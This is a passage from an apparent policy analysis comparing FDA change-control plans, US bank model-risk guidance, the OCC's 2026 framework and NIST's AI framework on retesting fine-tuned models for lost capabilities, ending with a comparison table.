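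A rule about loss of capability would therefore have to depend on measured results. Following such a rule takes more work than following a compute threshold, because a company has to run tests to find out whether the rule applies. A workable compromise is to require a small set of tests after any lasting change, and a full comparison where failure would have serious consequences. The taxonomy can help define "lasting". Afdideh and colleagues treat whether a change needs a new approval as a separate question, which depends on the product's purpose and risk.

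### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

US medical-device law has the most developed process for changing a model after approval. A manufacturer must normally submit a change to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if it could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, the law has also let manufacturers describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA authorises along with the device. They can then make those changes without a new submission for each one.

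The FDA's guidance, finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts:

- a description of each planned modification
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, with acceptance criteria
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including a comparison of the device with and without each modification, and of how the modifications affect one another

In a hypothetical example, a company sells a device that flags collapsed lungs on X-rays. The company's plan allows retraining on images from two new scanner models. The protocol could require the updated device to detect at least 90% of cases on the new scanners and to lose no more than one percentage point on the old ones. If the device improves on the new scanners but loses three points on the old ones, the company can't release it under the plan.

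The second criterion is effectively a forgetting budget. It has more legal force than internal limits such as the contract-review firm's, because the authorised plan defines which changes the manufacturer may make without a new submission. The guidance itself is a recommendation, though, and leaves the manufacturer to propose the tests. The baseline for comparison is also the authorised device, so if that device began as a general language model, the manufacturer would not have to show that the device kept the general model's other abilities.

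Outsiders often can't judge how well this works. Afdideh and colleagues cite audits of past and recent FDA submissions that found missing technical details, including some needed to assess a model's reliability and the effect of changes.

### Banking: guidance that stops short of language models

US bank regulators have long expected banks to validate the models behind lending and risk decisions. On 17 April 2026 the three main federal agencies replaced their 2011 guidance with a shorter version, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets and has no binding requirements. Supervisors won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe.

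Much of the guidance would suit an adapted language model. It advises banks to validate a model before first use and to base the extent and frequency of later validation partly on how the model changes. When a bank customises a model it has bought, sound practice includes documenting, justifying and evaluating the adjustments. A bank that needs a model urgently can use it before validation is complete, with limits on its use or closer monitoring. The guidance also warns that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds risk, even if the model is sound.

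However, a footnote excludes generative AI and agents, which the agencies call new and rapidly changing. Banks choose suitable controls for these systems themselves. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies planned to ask for information about how banks use them.

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners. Following an executive order, the framework uses "super intelligence" to mean what US law had called artificial intelligence (OCC, 2026). Its general principle is almost the reverse of a compute threshold: controls should increase with the possible consequences of failure, regardless of how technically sophisticated the system is. A simple agent that can start payments may therefore need more control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

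A bank may document what the system is for and reassess its risk before deployment and after a material change, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Monitoring can cover rare events that cause serious harm as well as average performance, which can hide lost abilities. The framework lists these points for examiners to consider and sets no requirements for banks.

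Suppose a bank fine-tunes a language model to draft replies to complaints about card payments. The April guidance doesn't apply to the model. Under the November framework, an examiner could ask whether the bank reassessed the model after training, and would have more reason to ask if the model could also issue refunds. The bank could answer well with a retention list and paired test results, although neither document specifically calls for them.

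### NIST's voluntary framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary and applies to any industry. It groups its recommendations under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It recommends that organisations show that a system is valid and reliable before deployment, document how far its results generalise, and monitor the pre-trained models they build on. These recommendations are binding only if a contract or another rule makes them so. Without one, Afdideh and colleagues overstate the framework's force when they describe retraining to correct drift, the gradual mismatch between a model and the world, as a necessary compliance control under it.

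The generative AI profile, which NIST added in July 2024, is more specific about adaptation. It recommends recording how an organisation has fine-tuned a model or connected it to a search system, including changes to data and parameters. It also notes that access to the untuned model helps to separate the effects of the original weights from those of fine-tuning. This comes closer than anything in the other documents compared here to recommending a test against the base model, but its purpose is to find the cause of a fault. The profile sets no limit on how much a model may lose, and its 12 categories of risk do not include loss of earlier abilities.

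### Duties and advice compared

In the last column, "indirectly" means that following the rule could reveal a lost ability even though the rule doesn't name the problem.

| Instrument | Status | What triggers it | Testing | Loss of earlier abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's migration advice | Advice | Replacing a model | Typical requests on both models | Indirectly |
| Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 terms | Binding contract; testing is advice | Using, modifying or distributing the model | Safety tests or monitoring for bias, advised in the model cards | No |
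| Apache 2.0 (Qwen3) | Binding licence | Distributing modified files | None | No |
| EU Act, general-purpose models | Binding duties; the one-third threshold is guidance | A significant change, presumed above one third of the original compute | Evaluations only for models with systemic risk | No |
| EU Act, high-risk systems | Binding, mostly from December 2027 | A substantial modification or a new high-risk purpose | Tests against preset metrics, and a new conformity assessment | Indirectly, for the assessed purpose |
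| FDA change plans | Optional, but binding limits once authorised | A planned change to an authorised device | The plan's own tests and acceptance criteria | Indirectly, for the authorised device |
| US bank guidance, April 2026 | Advice; excludes generative AI | First use, model changes or customisation | Validation and monitoring | Indirectly |
| OCC framework, November 2026 | Guidance for examiners | Deployment or a material change | Depends on the consequences of failure | Indirectly |
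| NIST framework and generative AI profile | Voluntary | Building, adapting or using an AI system | Validity and reliability tests, and monitoring | Indirectly, through access to the untuned model |
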